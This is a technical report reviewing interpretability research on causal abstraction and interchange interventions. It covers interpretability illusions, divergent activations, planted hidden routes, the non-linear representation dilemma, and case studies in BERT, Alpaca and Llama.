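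In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found similar directions for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. They took 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and trained a direction for each pair to make the model answer the question about the first fact with the answer to the second. This often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. They also showed that each such swap corresponds to a small edit of the MLP's weights, which could explain why other researchers had been able to edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

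### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that nothing prevents a network's activations from having components in the dimensions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction can overlap with those dimensions.

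Unit 3 of the toy network is an example. Raising unit 3 by 2 while lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so unit 3's direction has a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing this part leaves the swap with only 20% of its effect. The test would then reject the unit that Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

Without rescaling the shortened direction to length 1, unit 3 keeps 20% of the effect and the diagonal keeps 40%. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling, which the original code does, would make the drop larger, but in this example it restores the full effect for both. Their calculation needs correcting, but they are right that this test can't identify unit 3.

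Makelov and colleagues concede that nothing in the algebra makes unit 3 the true route through the toy network. If we rotate the network's coordinates, the diagonal becomes the direction that carries the input to the output, and the other two become a disconnected direction and a dormant one. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, and that these components have different functions.

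The two sides disagree about whether a variable must be located in a part of the network that is active on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues require the part of a direction that affects the output to vary with the variable when the network runs normally. Wu and colleagues don't, and they regard an effect found by swapping as a fact about the network's causal structure. Both can be right about the toy network, because changing the diagonal does change the output as if x had changed, even though x normally reaches the output through unit 3. The stricter requirement seems better for explaining how a model reaches its answers, since people who ask that usually want to know about the normal route. But it requires a choice of components, which causal abstraction doesn't specify.

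Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because they count flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything and because removing half of a tiny lead means little. But GPT-2's lead averaged about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1, and removing 47% of it leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Their own results also show that a component can contribute to the signal despite a low score. DAS scored 0% on each attention head in layer 8 separately, including two that earlier research had identified as sources of the signal, but about 48% on the heads' combined output.

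Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Training and testing a direction on the same pair of facts may only show that something in the layer can force one particular answer. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, which suggests the disagreement is more about interpretation than the results.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

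Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study the problem more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, where they call activations divergent if they fall outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. They prove that swapping individual units will eventually produce divergent activations unless every value of each unit can occur with every combination of values of the others. For example, suppose the ordinary values of two units fill a circle. If we take each unit's largest value from a different input, the result lies outside the circle, at about 1.4 times its radius from the centre. They also measured divergence in language models under three common kinds of intervention, including Boundless DAS. In each case, the changed activations differed more from ordinary ones than ordinary ones differed from each other.

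Divergence is often harmless. The rest of the network may ignore it, as network A ignores unit 3, or may respond only to whether an activation is positive, so that an unusual positive value has the same effect as a usual one. But whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A swap that doesn't change the final output may still change what happens in an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

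In one harmful case, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has three hidden units and answers A if any of them is active, but the third is inactive on every ordinary input. A common way to change a network's answer is to add the average difference between the two classes. Doing this to each of two class B inputs changed both answers to A, so the output alone doesn't show that the changes happened differently. One change came through a unit that some class A inputs also activate, and the other came entirely through the third unit.

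The third unit can also cause a problem that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a context signal and a third possible answer, C. When the signal is 0.8, the same change makes the network answer C, which it never does on ordinary inputs with a signal that weak. An intervention can therefore seem harmless in every context a researcher tests.

Their proposed remedy is to penalise divergence while training the alignment map. For each swap, they find ordinary inputs on which the high-level variables already have the values the swap should produce. They average the network's activations on those inputs and add a penalty that grows as the swapped activations move away from that average. In the toy network, the ordinary activations for x = 1 are (1, 0, 1). Swapping along a direction that gives units 1 and 3 equal weight produces exactly these activations,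 so the penalty would favour that direction over the diagonal.

A small penalty reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering the IIA. On an artificial task with ten classes, training with the penalty alone reduced divergence along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA was above 0.99 in both cases. The penalty also improved results when Grant and colleagues trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Still, it reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and they say that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that no hidden route remains.

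### The same problem in measures of influence

Computing influence, the older measure for ordinary programs, can also create cases that never occur. This is why the term −b scored 33 in the program a − b + c, where a always equals b. Grant and colleagues describe almost the same thing in a network. Two activations are always equal and have opposite output weights, so they cancel, but replacing just one can reverse the answer.

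Whether this is a fault depends on the question. An auditor may want to count b as used, in case the population changes. A researcher explaining how a network handles its usual inputs shouldn't conclude that the two activations determine its answers. The researcher is also more likely to be misled by accident, because DAS searches over infinitely many directions.

### Planting hidden routes

It is hard to find out how often this misleads researchers, because nobody knows the true routes in a trained network. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added hidden routes to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and made sure the routes stayed inactive on all their test prompts. After each of about 1.4 million interventions, they switched the added routes off to see whether the new answer depended on them. The interventions covered two tasks, choosing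 a pronoun and matching a verb to its subject.

The distance between swapped activations and ordinary ones turned out to be a poor warning sign that a success was misleading. Liu and Chen compared successes that relied on a planted route with successes that didn't. They scored each measure by how often it gave the higher value to the success that relied on the planted route, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance from the nearest ordinary activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading successes were usually closer to ordinary activations than the others.

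This can happen in the toy network if its inputs are only −1 and 1. Swapping unit 3 gives (−1, 0, 1), which is a distance of 2 from the nearest ordinary activations, while swapping along the diagonal gives (0, 1, −1), which is 1.4 away. Swapping unit 3 produces the larger divergence, but in a direction that doesn't affect the output.

Liu and Chen's own method records the range of values that each unit downstream of the swap takes on ordinary inputs with the same answer, then repeats the swap while keeping every unit within its range. If much of the support for the answer disappears, the swap was relying on unusual activity. The method scored 0.82 or higher when the planted route pushed individual units out of range. But when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, its scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A version that also checks combinations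 of units did better in most of those cases.

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted routes that were visible in individual units, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those routes. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual downstream activity reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%.

These results show that DAS will use a hidden route if one is available, but they don't show that trained models usually contain one. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on individual units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the verb task did so in one setting, but only after Liu and Chen had barred DAS from using the directions most likely to be genuine. Their method could also have missed routes that involve only unusual combinations of normal values.

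### Checks to run

The simplest precaution is to choose a location that signals can't bypass. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream, because everything the model has computed so far at that position in the text must pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP. If the claim is about an MLP or an attention head, researchers should also replace the whole component. If swapping one direction inside the component has a strong effect but replacing the whole component has none, the difference needs an explanation, although two real effects could be cancelling out. Running the same search on random weights is again a useful baseline.

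Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how much divergence an intervention causes and to test it in different contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of model merging, does both, on the grounds that an effect from a hidden route would probably vanish or reverse when the setting changes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares divergence at the tested position with divergence at the next position in the text. Divergence was similar at both, but only changes at the tested position strongly affected the model's stated confidence. This rules out general disruption as the explanation, but not a hidden route that starts at the tested position.

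Automatic warnings about harmful swaps are not always reliable. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a swap as harmful if the activations are unusual by one statistical measure of distance and the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. Swapping a genuine variable can easily meet both conditions, and in Liu and Chen's tests the distance measure scored as high as 0.82 in one case and as low as 0.32 in another.

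Confirming that a test can detect the intended difference is also useful. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) built pairs of networks with identical behavior, in which one network used a stored value and the other used a duplicate of it. Changing the stored value had the predicted effect in 64 of 64 cases when the network used that value, and in none of 64 when it used the duplicate.

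When a task allows it, the most direct check is to find a real input that should produce the same result as the swap. If we run network A on 1, 2, 3 and take unit 1 from 6, 3, 0, the activations become 9, 3, 2, exactly as they are on 7, 2, 3. In a larger network the match won't be exact, but researchers can compare the later layers after the swap with those on the real input. If a unit is active after the swap but inactive on every matching input, they should hold it at its usual value and check whether the answer stays the same.

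## Whether a successful test singles out one algorithm

If a hypothesis passes every interchange intervention and the checks for hidden routes find no problems, the network implements the algorithm in the formal sense, but it may implement others too. Network D, the adder that stores x, y and z in separate units and adds them only at the output, is a simple example. Units 1 and 2 together pass every test for x + y, units 2 and 3 pass every test for y + z, and units 1 and 3 pass every test for x + z. Network D adds all three digits in one step, so the tests can't identify two that it adds first.

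Network D passes for these three algorithms because of what its units store. But if researchers can translate activations in any way they like, nearly every network passes for nearly every algorithm, whatever its units store, so passing would provide no evidence about what the network computes.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the explanations that fit each one. Their main example computes a xor b with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched this network for explanations in two ways.

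Many formulas compute xor, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". In one search, Méloux and colleagues started from two such formulas and looked for units that passed every interchange intervention for the intermediate results. They found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each formula.

The other search started from the network. It looked first for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute xor after everything else is removed, and then for ways to label each unit in a circuit with a logic gate. It found 85 circuits with an average of 536 possible labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

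One unit could get two labels. Suppose a unit stores a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "a or b" if we count only 0 as "false", and "a and b" if we count only 2 as "true".

The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Units in each hidden layer | Alignments found from algorithms (median) | Labelled circuits (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 38 |
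| 5 | 3,700 | 910,000 |

These medians leave out networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network.

Training a network on more logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

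I would be wary of reading too much into the totals, because xor is an unusually weak test. Apart from some added noise, it has four inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source, compared with a million for the three-digit adder. Many algorithms can produce the same results on 16 pairs. The totals also count one algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network can contain two copies of a result. Still, the researchers are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why it would.

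### Whether we need a single explanation

Méloux and colleagues don't require an explanation to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control a network, several explanations can work equally well. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations give the same predictions.

They consider choosing the simplest explanation, for readers who want only one. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained, and they doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more unit. They think it is more promising to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out and to pass several independent tests.

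Network D's three explanations can all be true if each is taken to mean only that two of the digits affect the output through their sum. They conflict only if they are taken as claims about which digits the network adds first. To support a claim about that order, researchers also have to test the rival algorithms and find that they fail.

### Every algorithm in every network

In the formal definition of abstraction, nothing requires the alignment map to be a rotation. It can use any one-to-one translation of a layer's activations into new coordinates, provided that each high-level variable has its own coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the definition nearly empty. For any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions, some alignment map passes every interchange intervention. The conditions are:

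- **The inputs can be listed.** There may be infinitely many, but we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- **Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.** The activations in any layer are then enough to work out what the input was.
- **Every answer is reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give it.
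- **The algorithm fits.** The network has enough layers and units to give each variable a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- **The network solves the task.** It gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

None of these is very demanding, even the second, which sounds the strongest because a layer could discard information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights meet it with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network, and no two produced the same activations. The third can fail in language models, because some can't rank certain words first whatever their activations are, but this seems to be rare.

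The proof builds the map in two stages. It first translates the activations that ordinary inputs produce, so that each new coordinate alone identifies the whole input. This is possible because every input in an infinite list can have its own real number. The coordinate assigned to a variable is therefore enough to determine the variable's value, and a spare coordinate still identifies the base input after a swap.

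A swap then creates a combination in which one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. No ordinary input produces such a combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations. The proof uses activations that make the network's output match the algorithm's output for that combination. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

### A network that copies one bit

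The map can do the computing, as in this two-bit example. Unit 1 stores a, unit 2 stores b, and the network copies a from unit 1 to its output.

The hypothesised algorithm computes C = a xor b and then outputs C xor b. The two xors with b cancel, as in the proof of the impossibility theorem for splits, so the output is always a. The algorithm therefore gives the same output as the network on every input, although the network never computes an xor.

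Now translate the two units into coordinates u = unit 1 xor unit 2 and v = unit 2, and claim that u stores C:

| a, b | Units 1 and 2 | u, v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0). In the algorithm, the intervention sets C to 0, so the output should be 0 xor 1 = 1. In the network, it sets u to 0 and leaves v at 1. These values correspond to activations of 1 and 1 in the last row of the table, and the network outputs 1.

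The prediction is correct, and the claim passes on all 16 pairs. But a was 0 in both inputs, and the network only copied unit 1. The 1 came from the map, which computed an xor when it translated the coordinates back.

Restricting the test to rotations helps here, because with (0, 0) as the base, the sources (0, 1) and (1, 0) should both change the output to 1, and no rotation achieves both. The checks for unusual activations don't help, since every swap produces activations that belong to a real input.

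When an algorithm has no such convenient map, we can build one by following the proof. We number the four inputs from 0 to 3 and set both u and v to the input's number. Ordinary inputs then produce four combinations, from (0, 0) to (3, 3), and swaps can produce 12 more. We send each of those 12 to any unused activations that give the desired output, so the map becomes a list of 12 answers.

### Random networks that pass

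A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments with a non-linear map built from an invertible neural network.

They started with the task of checking whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched. With rotations, they reproduced the earlier result, where the scores for the two comparisons fell sharply by the third layer. With the non-linear map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The original finding about where the network stores the comparisons therefore depends on the restriction to rotations.

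They then tried networks with random weights, which can't do the task and so don't even meet the theorem's fifth condition. The most complex maps still reached an IIA above 80%. This control had been reassuring because rotations had failed to find the algorithm in small random networks.

The result was more extreme for language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and found perfect alignments at every size when the weights were random. The task, as in the earlier experiments on GPT-2, was to finish a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the model only had to rank one name above the other. The high-level variable was whether the two names appeared in the same order both times.

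The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, even before the model had learned anything. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores broadly followed the model's progress.

But powerful maps didn't make every hypothesis pass. The hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object, which DAS had already rejected, scored about 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it scored 99% on those examples. When they trained it on 1,280,000, it couldn't get above 55% even on the training examples. A perfect map exists, according to the theorem, but theirs was probably too small to represent it.

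### What the linear restriction assumes

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations or other linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other form, but if they allow any map, a perfect score proves nothing. Researchers who use probes had a similar argument over how complex a probe should be, which Sutter and colleagues say remains unsettled.

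Some networks store variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of their activations and its position in the size. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no choice of directions separates the positions. However, as of 2025, they knew of no large pretrained language model that had been found to store a variable non-linearly.

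The Pythia results make linear maps look better, since their scores rose as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can do part of the task.

I think it's sensible to treat linearity as part of the hypothesis. A high DAS score then supports the claim that a layer stores a variable in a form that a rotation can isolate. This claim is narrower than "the network computes this variable", but the test can refute it, and random networks usually failed the test when researchers used rotations. A low score doesn't show that the variable is absent.

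### The same argument about rocks

Philosophers debated a version of this question long before anyone applied it to neural networks. On an early account, a physical object implements a computation if we can pair its states with the computation's states so that the two sequences match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that this condition is far too easy to satisfy.

A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different physical states. We can pair the first state with the first step of a program, the second with the second step, and so on. If such a pairing were enough to run a program, the rock would run this one. It would also run any other program with as many steps, so the claim that a brain or a computer runs a particular program would be empty.

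David Chalmers replied that matching one sequence of states isn't enough for an object to implement a program. The object must also be one that would have responded correctly in situations that didn't occur. A computational state should also have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object, and these parts should affect one another as the program specifies. The rock fails because it has no part that stores x, meaning a part where a change would alter the later states as the program requires.

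Causal abstraction makes this reply precise by using interventions to test what would have happened. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger version of the old objection. Nearly every algorithm passes even when the test requires separate parts and correct responses to interventions, because one can choose the coordinates freely, much as Putnam and Searle could pair up states freely.

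### An account that accepts the theorem

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose the principle of "no computation without abstraction". A system implements an algorithm only if we can re-describe the system one-to-one in new coordinates so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the re-described system. They put no other limit on the re-description, and they accept that the principle does not rule out the contrived maps in the theorem.

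Their own example is a circuit that checks whether two pairs of inputs are both matching or both mismatched. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses D₁. Another part, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

The obvious algorithm has a variable for each pair and compares the two variables. The circuit has no part for the second pair, but we can recover the second variable by comparing D₁ with D₂, so the algorithm is an abstraction of the re-described circuit. However, to set the algorithm's first variable to "match", we have to fix D₁ at "match" and also rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it checks only the second pair.

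The three authors are inclined to say that the circuit does implement the algorithm. They favour the view that we can use a good causal explanation to control a system and to predict what would happen if we changed it. They argue that the theorem provides such an explanation because its proof gives a method for changing the network's behaviour in the algorithm's terms.

I don't find this convincing as an account of how a network works. Someone who can set unit 1 in the copying network can make it output anything. They can use the algorithm to choose that output, but they could do the same with any other network whose output they could set, so their control reveals almost nothing about the copying network.

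Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people will feel that their circuit doesn't really use the algorithm, and trace this feeling to generalisation. We only see part of a system's behaviour, and we want an explanation to predict the rest. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does it by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should also manage pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. They think we can expect such predictions to work only if the variables are in a form native to the system, so that new inputs reach them the same way old ones do. This could also justify the preference for linear maps.

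They cite one encouraging result, in which variables that researchers found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would be right on unfamiliar versions of a task, including one with prices in Turkish lira.

### Whether new inputs expose a bad map

The experiments offer some support for testing on new inputs. In the main test of Pythia, the sentences were new but the names weren't. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the non-linear map, it failed on the random model but still scored perfectly on the trained one. The map for the random model had apparently learned something about particular names that didn't help with new ones.

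But the map also scored over 80% on a random network when the inputs were pairs of objects. Those objects were lists of random numbers, so the ones in the test were almost certainly absent from its training data. The map probably learned a general rule for checking whether two lists are the same. Testing on new inputs can detect a map that has memorised answers, but not one that has learned such a rule.

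We can see this by changing the copying network to use whole numbers. It still stores a and b and outputs a. The algorithm now computes C = a + b and outputs C − b, and the map is u = unit 1 + unit 2 and v = unit 2. With (2, 5) as the base and (1, 9) as the source, C becomes 10, so the output should be 10 − 5 = 5. In the network, u becomes 10 and v stays at 5, so unit 1 becomes 10 − 5 = 5, and the network outputs 5. This works for all whole numbers, so no test on new inputs will find a mistake.

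We can find a mismatch with a cruder experiment, which is to remove unit 2 from the network. The algorithm needs b for its last step, so removing b at that point should spoil the answer, but removing unit 2 leaves the answer unchanged. A defender of the map could correctly reply that removing unit 2 changes u as well as v. But then the simplest possible change to the network corresponds to two changes to the algorithm that happen to cancel, which is a good sign that the algorithm describes the network poorly.

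### Limits on the map

The map in this last example is linear, so a ban on non-linear maps isn't enough to exclude it. A rotation has to read a variable and write it along the same direction, whereas this map reads a + b and writes the change into unit 1 alone. Here is how different restrictions treat three claims from this report:

| Maps allowed | p has its own place in the "and" network (true) | The recurrent network stores each position separately (true) | The copying network computes a + b (false) |
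|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of whole units | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Rotations | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Any reversible linear map | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Any one-to-one map | Passes | Passes | Passes |

No row is correct for all three networks. Rotations do best on the two networks with simple linear storage, but they can miss variables that a network stores along directions that aren't at right angles to each other.

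The equation that defines abstraction can't determine which coordinates we should use to describe a network's activations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, a 2026 paper on features that a model learns in blocks, uses the fact that one-to-one translations can be composed with other exact transformations. If an algorithm is an abstraction of a network, it is therefore also an abstraction of the network in any other coordinates, once we adjust the map to compensate. Any reason to prefer particular coordinates has to come from elsewhere, such as how the next layer uses the activations.

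Méloux and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own measure, CAE, in their 2026 comparison on simulated systems. They say it can't by itself exclude maps that someone has made complex enough to pass. They list three partial remedies: giving each variable its own group of low-level variables, penalising maps that assume away a causal influence, and replacing several variables at once. The first remedy excludes the false claim about the copying network if the groups must consist of original units, but it also excludes the true claim about the "and" network. Replacing several variables at once doesn't help with the copying network, because the prediction is still right when u and v both take new values.

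Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case. Researchers with a reason to expect that the model stores information linearly should use only linear maps, and others will have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. In either case, it makes sense to choose the type of map before seeing the results, run the same search on a random network, and test on new names or objects as well as new sentences.

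### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first saying what that algorithm is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Because many interpretations can fit the same network, Sun and Toneva compare families of implementations rather than individual explanations.

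Sun and Toneva can't list every implementation of an algorithm, so they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. They measure the similarity of two networks by how well a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. If a network is consistently more similar to its own variants than to a second network, the two networks probably use different algorithms. If the second network is about as similar to it as its variants are, the two networks probably use the same algorithm. The resulting score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

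They tested congruity on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The measure therefore detected both small and large differences between algorithms in a case where the right answer was known.

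Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing the right name. Earlier studies had found that models of different sizes in the same family use the same circuit, but that the circuit differs between the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

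The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first because the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if both used the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva also can't fully explain why two of the Pythia models were unusually similar to GPT-2 models.

Sun and Toneva's method also depends on the choice of maps, because it defines implementations relative to a class of allowed alignments. If that class contains every possible map, any network that solves the task can count as an implementation of any algorithm for it, as in the theorem. If it contains only one map, two networks might have to be identical to count as equivalent. Their measure of similarity also ignores any difference that a linear map can undo. Networks A and B would therefore count as the same under this measure, because the matrix Q turns the activations of one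 into those of the other, even though A adds x and y first and B adds y and z first.

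## What trained networks have been shown to compute

Most studies of trained networks swap whole activations or linear subspaces of them, so they avoid the unrestricted maps that let almost any hypothesis pass. Some networks compute an intermediate result and use it, while others seem to go straight from the question to the answer. A single network may do either, depending on the task and example.

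### Comparing phrases in BERT

The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues that introduced the three-digit adder also tested BERT on a hard language task. BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

A tree-shaped algorithm gets every question right by comparing the matching words in the two sentences, then the matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. The training set was only just large enough for a simple symbolic program to work out the remaining answers, so memorising it would not be enough to do well on the test. BERT scored 88.5% on the test questions. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, scored 99.4% on its training examples but only 46.3% on the test.

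For each pair of matching phrases, Geiger and colleagues tested the hypothesis that BERT works out how the two phrases are related and then uses only this relation. For example, "every baker eats bread" implies "every angry baker eats bread", because "angry baker" is narrower than "baker". If we replace this relation with one in which the second phrase is broader, the answer should change from "implies" to "neither".

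They tried a million swaps at each of many locations above the relevant words and BERT's special tokens. For the object's adjective and noun, the best location was in layer 4, above the first sentence's adjective. For almost every kind of phrase, they found a substantial set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. The sets were much smaller for the LSTM.

Probes could decode the relation between the phrases at nearly every location, even after a correction for their performance on a control task. But swaps that should change the answer succeeded at only a few of those locations, so the probes were little help in finding where BERT used the relation.

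Each hypothesis had only one intermediate variable, so the tests don't show that BERT follows the whole tree. Also, a location that passes might store the words themselves rather than the relation between them, as the later DAS study found in BERT on the negation task.

### Two comparisons in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, moved from networks trained for one task to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if a price fell within a range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and it was right 85% of the time.

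They compared four algorithms, each of which answers every question correctly:

| Hypothesised intermediate result | IIA with random directions | Best IIA with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | About 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | About 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | About 0.60 | 0.70 |
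| The range itself | About 0.60 | 0.72 |

Alpaca has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so trying every possible number of directions with ordinary DAS would take thousands of searches. Boundless DAS learns the number of directions and the rotation together:

1. Rotate the activations to get a numbered list of 4,096 directions.
2. Put a movable boundary, b, somewhere in the list. Directions before it take their values from the source, and directions after it keep their values from the base.
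3. Blur the boundary so that gradient descent can move it. Direction k takes a share of about 1/(1 + e^((k − b)/β)) from the source and the rest from the base.
4. Gradually reduce β, which controls the blur, and finally round every share to 0 or 1.

A direction 50 places before the boundary takes 73% of its value from the source when β is 50, and almost all of it when β is 5. If there are two variables, each gets its own section of the list of directions. In successful searches, a variable needed 5% to 10% of the directions, or about 200 to 400. In failed searches, the boundary shrank until no directions were left to swap.

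The two comparisons appeared at around layer 10 of 32, just after the price, and later layers copied them to the final token. The swaps can distinguish a stored comparison from a stored price. Suppose the source has a price of $3 and a range of $2 to $6, while the base has a price of $4 and a range of $5 to $9. Copying "above the lower limit" should change the base's answer to yes, while copying the price would leave it at no, because $3 is also below $5. But copying both the price and the lower limit would also change it to yes, so the score can't show that Alpaca has made the comparison by that point.

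The directions also worked in new settings. Directions that Wu and colleagues trained on a range of $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.95 on a range of $2.51 to $5.51. Directions trained on the original yes-or-no wording scored 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False". On a random network of the same size, the search scored 0.69, barely more than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and its score fell to zero in the new settings.

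The midpoint and range hypotheses still scored 40% and 48% of the way from their random baselines to Alpaca's accuracy. This doesn't necessarily mean that Alpaca sometimes uses them, because different algorithms often give the same answer.

### Two-step questions with and without a visible middle step

A model asked for the capital of the country where a landmark stands could first find the country, or it could have learned a direct association between the landmark and the capital. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied 18 tasks of this kind, which they write as g(f(x)). For the ruin Taq-i Kisra, f gives Iraq and g gives Baghdad. Each prompt contained ten examples that showed the input and final answer but not the middle step.

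When Llama 3 (3B) could do both steps separately, it still failed to combine them 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. On a set of four tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest (405 billion parameters), but it didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the middle step, f(x), with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to show which words they favour. They scored each example by the highest rank f(x) reached, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/10 for tenth and so on. Of the examples Llama answered correctly, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the middle step was usually either easy to see or almost absent.

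When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared as an intermediate result in nearly every example. Given "bogus", for instance, Llama internally represented "authentic" before producing "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. When the task was to add 100 to a number and double the result, the sum appeared in some examples but not others. The visibility of the intermediate result was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so a model can apparently answer well whether or not that result is visible.

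The difference seems to depend on how the model represents the words. In some tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to any input's representation brings it close to the right answer's representation. The middle step was less visible in tasks where this worked better (r² = 0.65). This is consistent with a model needing intermediate steps mainly for relations it hasn't learned as a single association in training.

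The logit lens shows only what is in the activations, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also ran swaps. They took the activation in which the English opposite of one word was easiest to read, from a prompt asking for German, and put it into a prompt asking for the Spanish opposite of another word. If the activation held the English opposite, the model should translate that into Spanish. The average changes in the scores of four possible answers were:

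| Answer | Change |
|---|---|
| Spanish for the opposite of the base's word (the original answer) | −0.95 |
| German for the opposite of the base's word | −0.40 |
| Spanish for the opposite of the source's word (the predicted answer) | +0.20 |
| German for the opposite of the source's word | +0.24 |

The predicted Spanish answer rose after the swap. This is good evidence that the model uses the opposite, because the source prompt asked for German and the base prompt contained a different word. But the swap did much more to remove the original answer than to produce the predicted one. The German answer rose slightly more than the Spanish one, so the activation must also have carried information about German.

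The evidence for direct routes is weaker because it is mostly a failure to find a middle step. Llama might represent a film's director in a form that the logit lens can't read. A second decoding method gave similar results, but its relationship with the word representations was weaker (r² = 0.30). A swap between two arithmetic tasks mainly carried over the source's finished answer, so a middle step can be visible without the swapped activation supplying it.

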